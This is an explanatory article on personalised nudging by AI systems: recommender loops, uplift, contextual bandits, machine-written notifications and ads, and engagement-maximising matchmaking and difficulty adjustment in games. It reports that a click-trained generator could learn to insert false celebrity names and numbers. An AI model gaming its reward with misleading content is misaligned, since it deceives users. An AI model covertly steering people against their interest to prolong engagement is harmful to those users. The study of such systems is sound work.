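# Personalised nudging by AI systems and its oversight

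## What a nudge is and who designs it

Personalised nudging steers people's choices with prompts, orderings, offers and messages that software tailors to each person. Social media platforms, online shops and game companies use it. Their software records what a user does, estimates which changes to the screen will alter what that user does next, and makes those changes. Designers write some of the prompts in advance, and the software only picks among them. The software derives other nudges from the data alone, and the company running it may not know they exist. Anyone overseeing this influence therefore has to start by asking which parts of it a designer chose.

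### Nudges and choice architecture

The term comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* (2008) defines a nudge as a feature of how options are presented that predictably changes what people do, without removing any option or significantly changing their incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a school canteen is a nudge, but banning junk food or taxing sweets is not, because a ban removes an option and a tax changes the price. Choice architecture is the setting in which people meet their options, including the order, defaults, wording and timing. Whoever arranges it is a choice architect, usually without realising it. Examples include the official who lays out a ballot paper and the doctor who describes two treatments to a patient.

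A default is the option that takes effect when a person does nothing, and pension saving is the usual example of its power. Many American employers offer a retirement plan that new staff must fill in a form to join. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs everybody up, and employees fill in a form only if they want to leave. In a case that Thaler and Sunstein describe, enrolment of new employees rose to 90 per cent immediately and passed 98 per cent within three years. Among workers who joined a firm before such a change, participation began at about 25 per cent and peaked near 80 per cent, according to a graph in the US National Bureau of Economic Research's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*.

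Few workers leave after being enrolled by default. At four companies that switched to automatic enrolment, the share of participants who dropped out in the first year rose by only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. Thaler and Sunstein take this as a sign that the default gave workers roughly what they wanted, though they grant that inertia explains some of it. But a nudge can change the behaviour its designer measures much more than the outcome its designer wanted, and automatic enrolment raises saving much less than it raises enrolment. In *Smaller than We Thought*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) analysed nine plans, allowed for employees who change jobs and withdraw their balances, and estimated the long-run rise in saving at 0.6 per cent of income.

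An employer cannot avoid influencing employees' choices by declining to nudge. The form must either have a default or require a choice, and requiring a choice also affects what people do. When one company replaced voluntary sign-up with a compulsory yes or no, participation rose by about 25 percentage points. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that no design is neutral. The same is true of a screen, because something has to appear first.

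Thaler and Sunstein wanted choice architects to use their influence for the chooser's good, as the chooser would judge it, and some later writers build that aim into the definition of a nudge. Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, point out that on a strict reading, an airline website that steers customers into extras they do not need is not nudging them. Thaler and Sunstein's one-sentence definition leaves the aim out, which has a practical advantage because an auditor can establish that a screen changes behaviour before anyone settles whether the change is good.

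A dark pattern is an interface design that pushes users towards choices against their own interest. Ganapini and Panai (2023), in *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children*, a white paper on social media and video games, group the dark patterns in games by what they target. Some keep players in the game longer, some get them to spend more through small purchases, and some use friendships and social rewards, for instance by offering players a bonus for each friend they bring to a subscription service. Dark patterns and nudges partly overlap. A pre-ticked box for a paid extra is both. A cancellation procedure nine screens long is a dark pattern but hardly a nudge, because it is not easy to avoid.

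### Recommender systems and their objectives

A recommender system is software that predicts what each user will respond to and selects or orders what that user sees. It chooses the next video, the products under "you might also like" and the posts at the top of a feed. Jesse and Jannach argue that this is already nudging, even before anyone adds a badge or a reminder. Showing a small part of the catalogue hides the rest, and ranking puts some items where they are easiest to choose. *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge* (Mills, 2022) repeats an older estimate that on a typical day Facebook's feed picked out around 300 posts for a user from a pool of about 1,500. This selection fits the definition of a nudge if the user can still find the other 1,200 posts by some other route, but not if the software removes them altogether, because that takes options away.

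The system's choices depend on its objective, the quantity that its operator sets it to maximise, such as clicks, minutes of use or spending. Users mostly want to find things they will like. Providers want that too, but they also want sales and engagement, and these aims can conflict. Jesse and Jannach give the example of a recipe service whose software has learned that a user likes unhealthy food. Without intervention, it will keep ranking such dishes at the top. They suggest leaving the ranking unchanged and highlighting a healthier dish further down. The user would then face two nudges on one page: the highlighting, which a designer added deliberately, and the ranking, which came from the objective and the user's history.

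### Hypernudges

The layout of a canteen counter stays the same until somebody changes it, but software can continuously update a choice environment for each person using data. The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the word "hypernudge" for this. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016) compares a speed hump with the navigation function of Google Maps. Neither compels drivers, who can take the hump fast and put up with the jolt, or ignore the suggested turn. But the hump is the same for every vehicle, including ambulances, whereas Google Maps updates its suggestions using the car's current position and live traffic.

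Yeung describes three flows of data behind the updating. First, data on a person's behaviour and surroundings feed a growing profile, and the choice environment changes to match it. Second, the data go back to the choice architect, who can store them and use them for other purposes. Third, trends across all users alter what each person sees. A single hypernudge on Facebook can also affect millions of people at once, whereas a speed hump affects a vehicle or two at a time.

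Mills, a behavioural scientist, found the idea of a hypernudge suggestive but loose. He defines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback", and says they differ from other nudges in how fast they change and how many sources of data change them. On this definition, any single nudge within the system may be ordinary. Mills argues that personalisation is not the difference, because quite crude nudges can be personalised too. For example, one scheme sent American high-school students text messages about applying for financial aid. Students who had not started were reminded to begin, those who were halfway were reminded to finish, and those who were done were reminded to gather the remaining papers. The scheme needed only a short computer script and the schools' existing messaging system.

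A nudge must be easy to avoid, but under this definition a series of nudges can be hard to avoid even when each prompt is trivial to ignore. A driver who ignores a speed hump is done with it once he has driven over it, whereas Google Maps keeps giving him instructions until he complies or switches it off. Switching off a map is easy, but getting away from the nudges on Facebook or TikTok also means giving up the friends and videos there. Mills infers this from the structure of such systems and does not measure how hard the nudges are to avoid, so the size of the burden on actual users remains an empirical question.

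### Four ways a nudge can come about

In Yeung's account, there is still a choice architect with a purpose. She writes that the software configures what people see "in ways intentionally designed to influence" their decisions. Ganapini and Panai's white paper covers the same subject under the name AI-nudging, which others call hyper-nudging, as Ganapini (2023) notes in a research summary of the paper. But they doubt that the intention is always there, because a learning system keeps adapting to its users in pursuit of its goal and may come to use a nudge that nobody can trace back to the original design.

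Ganapini and Panai distinguish "digital nudges", which people design entirely, from "AI-enhanced nudges", in which an AI system arranges or produces the influence. A draft international standard, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging*, also distinguishes AI-enhanced nudges but counts them as a subcategory of digital nudges. The German edition of the draft, DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), includes in its contents list a process for detecting nudges, which is most useful to a company that may be running nudges it did not knowingly install.

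Each family has two members. A hypothetical case shows how the four differ. A player of a phone puzzle game has just lost a level and is about to tap the exit button, but the game's maker wants players to keep playing.

In the simplest case, a person designs a single nudge. For example, a designer writes the message "Leave now and lose your five-day streak", sets it to appear whenever someone taps the exit, and makes "Stay" large and green and "Leave" small and grey. The designer has decided the wording, look, timing and audience, which is everybody. The program only displays the message.

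People can also design a sequence, which Ganapini and Panai call a funnel of nudges. After the first lost level, the game offers a free hint. After the second, it shows that a friend is one level ahead. Pressing the exit button brings up the streak message, and a notification follows at six in the evening. Players take different paths, since someone who never loses never sees the hint. But the designer wrote every branch, so anyone with the script can work out what a given player will get. The text messages about financial aid belong here too, because a person wrote each rule for personalising them.

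When an AI system arranges nudges, the designers write the messages but don't decide which player gets which one, or when. Suppose they write forty hints, offers, warnings and notifications for a game, and tell the system to maximise the number of minutes a player stays after first trying to leave. The system tries items on players, records who stayed, and adjusts which item appears, when, how often and after what. One player might see a friend's score immediately, while another sees nothing until the third loss and then gets a message about a new set of puzzles. Ganapini and Panai observe that the system also chooses on different grounds from a designer. A designer reasons about causes, and expects a message about a player's streak to work because people hate to lose what they have. The system relies on correlations, such as the fact that players with a similar record stayed longer after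 seeing that message.

A system can also generate a nudge itself, without a stock of prepared nudges to choose from. The makers of the game set the objective and let the system control variables such as the difficulty of the next level, the pause before a reward, the tempo of the music and the colours. The system varies them and tracks the results. These might show that players who play late and tap quickly stay longer when they lose by a single move and the next level starts without a pause. The system would then produce more narrow defeats for those players. This counts as a nudge because they can still close the game and nothing costs them more or less than before. People chose the objective and the variables, but the system selected the combination and the players to use it on. Nobody wrote the narrow defeat into a design document as a way to keep players, and the developers may notice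 only that average playing time has gone up.

The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. Ganapini and Panai concede that their definitions may look arbitrary, and in one passage they describe both AI-enhanced kinds as fully self-generated, which blurs the difference between a system that picks nudges from a stock and one that has no stock. A social media feed is also hard to classify. People made the posts, mostly without intending them as nudges, but the system nudges each user through the order it works out afresh for them. That brings a feed closer to the self-generated kind, even though designers decided that there should be a ranked list. Ganapini and Panai also warn that expected nudges can combine into an unintended one, so approving every item in a stock does not settle the stock's overall effect. For example, five well-timed reminders, each harmless alone, might keep a child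 up past midnight. A single game can contain all four kinds at once, and the player cannot tell from a message, a level or a "Leave" button which kind it is.

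## How a recommender chooses a nudge for one user

A recommender system chooses a nudge for one user by running a loop. It logs what the user does and condenses the log into a numerical profile. It uses the profile to predict how the user would respond to each thing it could show, then uses those predictions to choose an item, an order, a notification or a time to show something. It logs the user's response, so the next prediction uses slightly different data. Engineers design the loop and set its objective, but on a large platform nobody reviews the individual choices.

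### From the log to the screen

The log holds much more than purchases. Pinterest, a site for collecting and sharing images, ranks search results using up to 16,000 of a user's actions over two years, according to PYMNTS's *Pinterest’s AI Bet on Visual Search Begins Paying Off in Revenue*. *HGenPush* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the records that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, uses for its notifications. They include the videos a person has watched, recently and over the long term, with each one's author, topic and playing time. They also include the notifications Kuaishou has sent the person, which of those the person tapped, and fixed facts such as age and gender, which help most when the person has little history.

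Software turns these records into an embedding, a list of numbers that places each user near others who behave similarly. Suppose a simplified system gives every user and every video two numbers. A user at (0.8, 0.1) and a cooking video at (0.9, 0.2) have a match score of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. For the same user, a football video at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17. The system starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until the videos each user watched get high scores for that user. The first number comes to represent cooking through these adjustments, without anyone specifying it. A real profile may have hundreds of numbers, most of which don't correspond to anything a person could name.

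Advertisers use such profiles too. *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026) describes a seven-day test in which engineers added embeddings of web users to an existing ad-ranking system. The click rate rose by 2.13 per cent.

The system next predicts how the user will respond to each candidate, such as the chance of a tap or the number of minutes watched. Based on these predictions, it may show the item with the highest value, put it first in a list, hold it back until the evening or show nothing. Changing the order of a list can be enough to change what people choose. When a delivery app changed the model that ranks its shops, the new order had a clear effect on where people bought but little effect on whether they bought. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026) reports that, over two weeks in ten countries, the rate at which customers ordered from a shop for the first time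 rose by 5.5 per cent, while the overall conversion rate rose by 0.16 per cent.

The last step, feedback, can be fast. In part of Kuaishou's advertising business, a user's latest actions trigger new predictions, which the app stores until it next shows an advertisement. *OneLatent* (2026) reports that this system raised advertising spending by 5.2 per cent in a week-long test in September 2026, and that the company then extended it to all traffic.

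### What the system infers, and how it goes wrong

A profile can consist of guesses about things the user never disclosed. In *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents*, Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov (2024) describe how a smartphone could estimate a person's mood from the words they type and their daily routine from travel and shopping. The time they take to answer messages could help indicate which cognitive biases they are prone to, and a learning algorithm could then match them to a stock of prepared nudges. The position paper reports no measurements, so it establishes only that the data for such inferences exist.

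iFood, a Brazilian food-delivery company, predicts how lapsed customers will respond to different discounts (*LCM-Promo*, 2026). It groups the customers by city, mealtime and how inactive they have become, then estimates an average response for each group. The offer a customer gets therefore depends partly on what similar people did.

These inferences can go wrong, partly because a click doesn't show why somebody clicked. *Design Your Ad* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese retailer JD.com and two universities, gives the example of a shopper who clicks on a bookshelf because the text promises "baby grade" materials, and on a lipstick because the picture has a pink background. A system that looks only at pictures or only at text will misread one of these clicks. The shopper's history might also include a teapot and a table, which don't help the system decide how to advertise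 lipstick.

Even a correctly interpreted click may mean little. Liang and colleagues note that clicks mainly reflect initial interest, not whether the content was worth the user's time. They therefore train Kuaishou's system further on rewards computed from other user feedback. The version they deployed raised the number of daily users by 0.181 per cent.

Errors can also persist because a system only observes responses to what it has shown. If it shows only football to someone who prefers cooking, it will collect no evidence of the mistake. If that person clicks on a few matches because nothing better is on offer, the clicks will even appear to confirm that they prefer football.

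### Response and uplift

The user most likely to act is often not the one whom a nudge would influence most, since many people would have acted anyway. Uplift is the change in the probability of an action that a nudge causes in a given user:

uplift = P(action | nudge, user) − P(action | no nudge, user)

The first term is the probability that this user acts if the nudge appears, and the second is the probability that they act without it.

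Suppose an app can send one reminder, to either of two users. User A will open the app with probability 0.30 after a reminder and 0.28 without one. For user B, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.02. A system that ranks users by predicted response picks A. A system that ranks them by uplift, the increase in probability due to the reminder, picks B, because the reminder adds 0.08 for B and only 0.02 for A. Reminding 1,000 people like B would produce 80 extra visits, compared with 20 for 1,000 people like A.

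A company has to estimate uplift by comparing groups, because at any given moment it either sends a person the reminder or does not, so it cannot observe the difference directly. For example, the app might have 1,000 users who resemble B. It sends reminders to 500 of them and none to the other 500, a randomly chosen "held-out group". If 50 people in the first group open the app and 10 in the second, the rates are 10 and 2 per cent, and the estimated uplift is 8 percentage points. The system then applies that estimate to the next person who resembles them.

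Instagram's engineers encountered the difference between response and uplift with a daily notification that lists new stories, the short-lived posts of people a user follows. A model predicted who would click, and the app dropped notifications with a low predicted click rate. According to *Machine learning helps Instagram improve notifications* (2022), by Instagram's owner Meta, the average click rate rose as intended, but a large share of the notifications went to heavy users who would often have seen the stories anyway. The engineers then combined the predictions with causal inference, which estimates what a notification itself changes.

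Uplift matters most when a nudge uses up something scarce. If reminders were free and annoyed nobody, the app could send one to both A and B. But a discount costs money, and iFood wastes it on a customer who would have paid full price. For one month the company gave 10 per cent of its lapsed customers offers based on a language model's predictions of their response, while the other 90 per cent got offers based on its older forecasting method. Both groups had the same budget rules and procedure for allocating discounts. In the group with the new model, conversion rose by 1 per cent and promotion costs fell by 6 per cent, according to *LCM-Promo*, and iFood then extended the system to all lapsed customers. Pinterest uses similar reasoning to decide when to show shopping content among the images people browse. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution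 in Pinterest* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts both what a user will do and how much the shopping content would change it.

Ranking by uplift avoids pointless interruptions for users like A. It also concentrates nudges on the people whose behaviour is easiest to change. The formula doesn't account for whether the change is good for them, so a nudge to finish a language lesson and a nudge to make a purchase the buyer will regret rank equally if both have an uplift of 0.08.

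### Learning while choosing: the contextual bandit

A contextual bandit is an algorithm that picks an action for the present user, observes the response and updates its choice for similar users. It suits this task better than testing every message in a separate trial and using the winner from then on, because stocks of messages change constantly and the best message differs between users. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of them has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying the others to find out whether one pays better.

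Suppose the phone puzzle game can send its late-night players one of two messages, about their streak or about a friend's score. It has sent the streak message 100 times, and players opened it 20 times, a rate of 0.20. It has sent the friend message 25 times, and players opened it 4 times, a rate of 0.16. The algorithm scores each message by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its open rate, and the game sends the message with the higher score. In this example, the bonus is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of times the game has sent the message.

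| Round | Score of streak message | Score of friend message | Message sent | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 + 0.050 = 0.250 | 0.160 + 0.100 = 0.260 | Friend | Ignored |
| 2 | 0.200 + 0.050 = 0.250 | 0.154 + 0.098 = 0.252 | Friend | Ignored |
| 3 | 0.200 + 0.050 = 0.250 | 0.148 + 0.096 = 0.244 | Streak | Opened |
| 4 | 0.208 + 0.050 = 0.258 | 0.148 + 0.096 = 0.244 | Streak | … |

The game sends the friend message first, even though it has a worse record, because 25 attempts are too few to rule it out. After two failures, the message no longer ranks first. The game keeps separate counts for people who play in the morning, and the friend message may rank higher in those. A player who gets the friend message in round 1 is in effect taking part in an experiment, and nothing on the screen indicates this.

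The example rewards opened messages, so it measures response, not uplift. To measure uplift, the designers could add "send nothing" as a third option and count visits to the game instead of opened messages.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, developed the method for the front page of Yahoo, where one news story appeared in a large panel. Human editors maintained the pool of stories, and the algorithm chose which one each visitor saw. Their algorithm, LinUCB, does without separate counts for each group. It describes a visitor by a list of features x and picks the story a with the highest value of

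x·θₐ + α√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

The first part is the predicted click rate, where θₐ is a set of weights learned from earlier clicks on that story. The second part is the bonus for uncertainty. The matrix Aₐ records what kinds of visitor have already seen the story, so the bonus is large for a visitor unlike any of them. The parameter α sets how much the system experiments. A click from one visitor changes the weights, which changes the prediction for everybody with similar features.

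The researchers tested LinUCB on recorded visits, which is difficult because the log shows only how a visitor responded to the story that Yahoo displayed. From one week in May 2009, they used about 36 million events in which Yahoo had chosen the story at random, and counted an event only if LinUCB would have chosen the same story. LinUCB got 12.5 per cent more clicks than a simple bandit that ignored who the visitor was.

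The profiles behind this result were crude. Yahoo had more than 1,000 facts about each visitor, including gender, age band, location and reading habits, but the researchers reduced these to how closely the visitor matched each of five groups. Assigning everyone to the nearest group and keeping separate counts for each gave 11.6 per cent more clicks, nearly as good as LinUCB. The groups fitted some visitors badly. For about 15 per cent, no group accounted for more than half of their profile.

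In 2020, Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles published *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*, which describes a bandit they built to choose practice reminders for the language-learning app Duolingo. The app had previously picked at random from a pool of reminders written by the company's staff. According to Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo*, the engineers analysed about 200 million reminders from 34 days. They counted a reminder as successful if the learner completed a lesson after receiving it.

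That measure unfairly favoured some reminders. For example, a message about a long streak goes only to people with long streaks, most of whom practise anyway. So the engineers compared each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner. This comparison shows which reminder works best for that type, but it doesn't measure how many learners would have practised without any reminder.

Duolingo's researchers also found that a reminder works best when the learner has not seen it before. An ordinary bandit would keep repeating the best message until it lost its effect, so they lowered the score of any reminder the learner had seen recently and let it recover over time. They timed the recovery with the same forgetting curve that Duolingo uses for vocabulary. Within weeks, more learners were completing lessons more often, and the company credits the system with bringing back tens of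 thousands of new learners.

### Notifications on large platforms

Instagram has since had to correct for repetition as well. Its models optimise for clicks and time spent, and Meta's engineers acknowledge that such models can keep promoting the same creators and types of post (quoted in Social Media Today). Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a layer on top of these models that favours variety. If a candidate resembles recent notifications, for example in its author or type of content, the layer multiplies its score by a number between 0 and 1 (InfoQ, 2025). With a multiplier of 0.5, a notification that scored 0.8 drops to 0.4 and ranks below one unlike recent notifications that scored 0.5. Engineers set the weight of each kind of similarity by hand. Meta reports that users now get fewer notifications and engage with them at a higher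 rate.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has given its software more control over when to send notifications. Its Chinese video app Douyin, which has over a billion users, used to plan each person's notifications a day ahead. Software estimated the uplift from different numbers and times of notifications, then allocated notifications among users within an overall budget. The plan could not react to what a person did during the day. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement. Each time the new system runs for a user, it outputs whether to send a notification now and when to run again.

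ByteDance's system learned from six months of logs, with a reward when the user becomes active and a penalty when the user switches notifications off. The penalty has a weight, λ, between 0 and 1. Operators can change λ at any time without retraining the system, and so adjust how much they risk annoying users to gain more visits.

The system learned to time notifications according to each user's habits. If heavy Douyin users have not opened the app by evening, the system estimates that a notification has high value and becomes more likely to send one. It becomes less likely to notify people who rarely use the app, because by that hour they are unlikely to open it at all. Engineers added a few fixed rules, such as a pause of several minutes after every notification.

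In a two-week randomised test against the old system, the new one raised the number of days on which people used Douyin by 0.28 per cent and reduced the number of people who switched notifications off by 1.9 per cent. One part of the new system also cut the share of users who received more than 30 notifications a day by 9.3 per cent. On these measures the company and its users both gained, but the company has its own reason to limit notifications, since it can no longer reach people who switch them off. The 0.28 per cent rise is tiny for any one person but adds up to many extra days of use across a billion users.

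### From selecting messages to writing them

All of these systems used messages that somebody or something else had already supplied. Language and image models can now produce the messages. The goal is usually the same as before, and *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) formulates it as maximising the average amount by which the click rate of the generated text exceeds that of the text a person wrote for the same product.

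Meta trained a model called AdLlama to suggest new versions of an advertiser's text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. Advertisers had often run one advertisement with the same picture and several texts, so the researchers could pair a text that drew more clicks with one that drew fewer. They used these pairs to train a reward model, which scores any text by how well it should perform. AdLlama then wrote texts, the reward model scored them, and the researchers used the scores to adjust AdLlama so that its texts would score higher, with penalties for excessive length and for straying too far from its original way of writing.

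In a ten-week test in early 2024 with about 35,000 American advertisers, those who had access to AdLlama got a click rate 6.7 per cent higher than those whose model had only learned to imitate good advertisements. Advertisers chose which suggestions to use and could edit them. Meta's delivery system then favoured the versions that performed best.

Kuaishou's staff can write a few thousand notifications a day, far too few to cover the hundreds of millions of videos that users upload. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model turns a video into a written description, and a second uses the description to write several notifications in set styles, such as suspense, emotion or practical advice. A reward model, trained on pairs of notifications that the company had tested on real users, then picks the one likely to get the most clicks. The new texts replaced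 85 per cent of Kuaishou's machine-written notifications, and their click rate was 14 per cent higher. Daily users rose by only 0.067 per cent, which suggests that many of the extra clicks came from people who would have opened the app that day anyway.

Bie and colleagues also experimented with reinforcement learning, the method behind AdLlama, but decided against it. People click more when a notification contains a celebrity's name or a specific number, and a model that learns from clicks can learn to insert names and numbers that have nothing to do with the video. The researchers considered such false content unacceptable, so they kept a generator that imitates good examples and used the reward model to choose among its outputs.

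Even a good reward model can be badly wrong about a particular text. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that uses predictions to guide the writing but picks the winner by testing the texts on real users. For one campaign, the researchers tested 10 texts by people and 40 by a language model, after human reviewers approved the list. A bandit algorithm first divided the audience equally, then in each later batch showed the texts most likely to be the best to more viewers.

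The best AI text drew 45 per cent more engagement than the best human one, and AI texts took the top six places. This is partly because there were four times as many AI texts as human ones. If authorship made no difference, AI texts would still fill the top six places about a quarter of the time. The text the predictive model ranked first finished 43rd out of 50.

None of these deployed systems generates text for a single person. AdLlama generates it for an advertisement, PushGen for a video and Lee and colleagues' system for a campaign. Any matching of text to user happens afterwards, when a recommender selects from the existing texts. Xu and colleagues' model for JD.com, however, is designed to tailor advertisements to individual shoppers. It takes a shopper's past clicks, keeps those on products similar to the one being advertised, filters out details that seem irrelevant, and generates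 a picture and text together. The researchers built it with data on 1.1 million users and judged its output by how closely it resembled the advertisements those users had clicked.

A company using such a model could not check its advertisements the way Meta checked its 50 texts, because each text would be written for, and shown to, only one shopper. It could test whether personal texts beat general ones on average, but it would have to rely on a prediction for each individual text.

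## How games adapt opponents, difficulty and offers to each player

Game software can control what happens to a player, whereas the software behind a video feed can only choose which videos a person sees. A game can pick a weaker opponent, deal an easier arrangement of puzzle pieces, change the odds of winning a rare item or set the price of an extra life. Each round also gives the software clear feedback, because the player wins or loses and then plays on, pays or leaves. Players tend to attribute results to skill or luck, so they have little reason to suspect that software arranged them.

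Outsiders learn about these systems from patents, simulations, live experiments and companies' accounts of their own products. These sources differ greatly as evidence. A patent, for example, shows only that someone devised a method and sought exclusive rights to it.

### Choosing opponents

Matchmaking pairs players who are waiting for an online match. Most games try to pair people of similar skill, which they estimate with a rating that rises after a win and falls after a loss, as in chess. In *EOMM* (short for "engagement optimized matchmaking"), Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) questioned whether pairing evenly skilled opponents keeps people playing. Most of the researchers worked at the games publisher Electronic Arts (EA).

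They measured engagement by its opposite, churn, which is when a player stops playing for a set period. In one of EA's games, the share of players who did not play for the next seven days varied with the results of their last three matches.

| Last three results, most recent last | Share who stopped playing for a week |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
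| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

EOMM uses such patterns to choose opponents. Skill ratings first give the probability of each result for every possible pair of players. A second model then predicts how likely each player is to quit after each result, given that player's own recent record. The opponent affects this prediction only by making a win or a loss more likely. The cost of pairing players i and j is the sum of their risks, averaged over the possible results:

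cost(i, j) = Σ P(result) × [risk of i quitting after it + risk of j quitting after it]

Finally, an algorithm finds the way of pairing everybody in the waiting pool that has the lowest total cost.

Suppose four players are waiting for a match. Two are strong and have each lost their last two matches, and two are weak and have each won their last two. For simplicity, assume there are no draws and a strong player always beats a weak one. The system can pair players of similar skill, or it can pair each strong player with a weak one.

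| Pairing | Risks after the matches | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Strong v. strong, weak v. weak | (2.7 + 5.1) + (3.7 + 4.9) | 16.4 |
| Strong v. weak, twice | (2.7 + 4.9) + (2.7 + 4.9) | 15.2 |

Engagement Optimized Matchmaking (EOMM) would choose the uneven matches, because about 152 players across 1,000 such groups would then leave for a week, compared with 164 if the matches were even. The strong players, who are on a losing run, would get an easy win when another defeat might drive them away. Their weaker opponents would be bound to lose, but a defeat would raise their risk of leaving by only 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the strong players.

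The percentages in the example are averages for players who happened to have those records, though the example treats them as effects of winning and losing. Some of those who lost three times in a row might have left anyway. Chen and colleagues' model uses each player's last ten matches and how often they play, but it too was trained on past records rather than an experiment, so it predicts quitting without establishing what causes it.

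Pairing by skill is a special case of this method. Suppose the risk of quitting depends only on the result of the next match. The total risk for the two players is then risk(win) + risk(loss) if someone wins and 2 × risk(draw) if they draw. If the total is lower for draws, the best policy is to produce as many draws as possible, and pairing equals does that if equals draw more often. If the total is higher for draws, pairing by skill is the worst possible policy. If the risk instead depends only on a player's history, random pairing does as well as any other. In the EA game, about 20 per cent of matches ended in a draw whatever the gap in skill, so pairing equals could not reduce quitting by producing more draws. EOMM could reduce it only because players with different histories react differently to the same result.

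Chen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on 36.9 million matches by 1.68 million players. They counted players as lost after eight hours without another match. In pools of 500, EOMM kept an average of 261.2 players per round, compared with 259.7 for random pairing and 259.2 for pairing by skill. A method designed to lose as many players as possible kept 258.2, so the choice of opponents affected only about three players in 500. In pools of 100, pairing by skill kept more players than EOMM.

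Across the four larger pool sizes, EOMM kept on average 0.7 per cent more players than pairing by skill. The researchers calculate that this would compound to 15 per cent over twenty matches, but they drew new players for every round rather than following the same ones through all twenty. The model that chose the pairs also determined who quit, so the simulation could not expose mistakes in that model. The paper reports no trial on live players. It notes that a company could replace the objective with playing time or spending.

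In a month-long test in early 2024, Activision, which publishes the shooting game Call of Duty, reduced the role of skill in matchmaking for half of the North American players of Modern Warfare 3 without telling them, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024). GamesIndustry.biz reported in *Over 90% of Call of Duty players play less without skills-based matchmaking* that 90 per cent of them returned to the game less often. Insider Gaming reported that 80 per cent quit matches more often. These percentages do not measure how much each player's behaviour changed.

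Activision says in *Call of Duty Matchmaking Intel* (2024) that it considers skill when matching players because those who are badly outmatched abandon matches or stop playing multiplayer. Skill is only one factor, and internet connection quality matters most, according to the company's *Matchmaking Series* (2024).

Fairer matches seem to keep more people playing Call of Duty, but in EA's simulation they had no consistent advantage over random ones. The games differ, and Activision's live test is better evidence than EA's simulation, although Activision was assessing its own product. Both companies judged matchmaking by whether players kept playing. An outsider who sees evenly matched games cannot tell whether the company wants fairness for its own sake or because fair matches retain customers.

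EOMM considers one round at a time, but each result becomes part of the record a player brings to later matches. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, a more recent study in *Management Science*, models the whole sequence. It found that well-chosen matches can keep people playing longer without sacrificing overall balance, according to INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing*. That result also comes from a model, so it does not show that any company matches players this way.

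### Adjusting difficulty

A single-player puzzle or adventure game has no opponents to select, but its software can make the game easier or harder, which is called dynamic difficulty adjustment. Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga describe the usual method in *Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames* (2020). The software tracks a few variables, such as deaths or items collected, and compares them with the values expected of a player who suits the current difficulty. If the player is struggling, the software might weaken the enemies or make the next one drop a health potion.

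Games traditionally adjust difficulty so that players are neither bored nor frustrated. Sepulveda and colleagues advise designers to hide these changes, because noticing them spoils the experience. They suggest making changes while the player's character is dead, while a new scene loads or in places the player has not yet seen. Their reason is artistic, but hiding the changes also prevents players from knowing about them or objecting to them.

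Xue and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, replaced the aim of a suitable challenge with a quantity to maximise, the time a player stays in the game. They represent progress as a graph. Each point can stand for a level and the number of attempts a player has made at it, and from there the player may advance, try again or quit. Difficulty changes the probabilities of these steps. The expected number of rounds still to come is then

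E = 1 + w(1 − q₁)E₁ + (1 − w)(1 − q₂)E₂

Here w is the probability of winning the current round, q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of quitting after a win and after a loss, and E₁ and E₂ are the expected numbers of further rounds if the player advances or tries again, respectively.

Suppose a player has failed a level three times. After a win, 5 per cent of such players quit and the rest play 20 more rounds on average. After another loss, 20 per cent quit and the rest play 12 more. If the player has a 30 per cent chance of winning, the expected number of rounds, E, including the next one, is 1 + 0.3 × 0.95 × 20 + 0.7 × 0.80 × 12, or about 13.4. Raising the chance to 50 per cent increases E to 15.3, so a system that maximises E makes the level easier. If the player is near the end of the game and a win leaves only 5 further rounds, the same change reduces E from 9.1 to 8.2, so the system keeps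 the level hard. The system chooses the difficulty that makes people play longest, and helps a struggling player only when doing so prolongs play.

EA put this method into several of its games, where Xue and colleagues report up to 9 per cent more engagement and a neutral effect on revenue. EA also holds a patent on difficulty adjustment, issued in 2019. Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323* describes how the software uses data about a player to select a level's seed, a number that determines how the level turns out. Two people on the same numbered level could therefore face different challenges. EA later resubmitted a related application from 2016. According to HEXUS, one motive in it is that developers want people to play for as long as possible.

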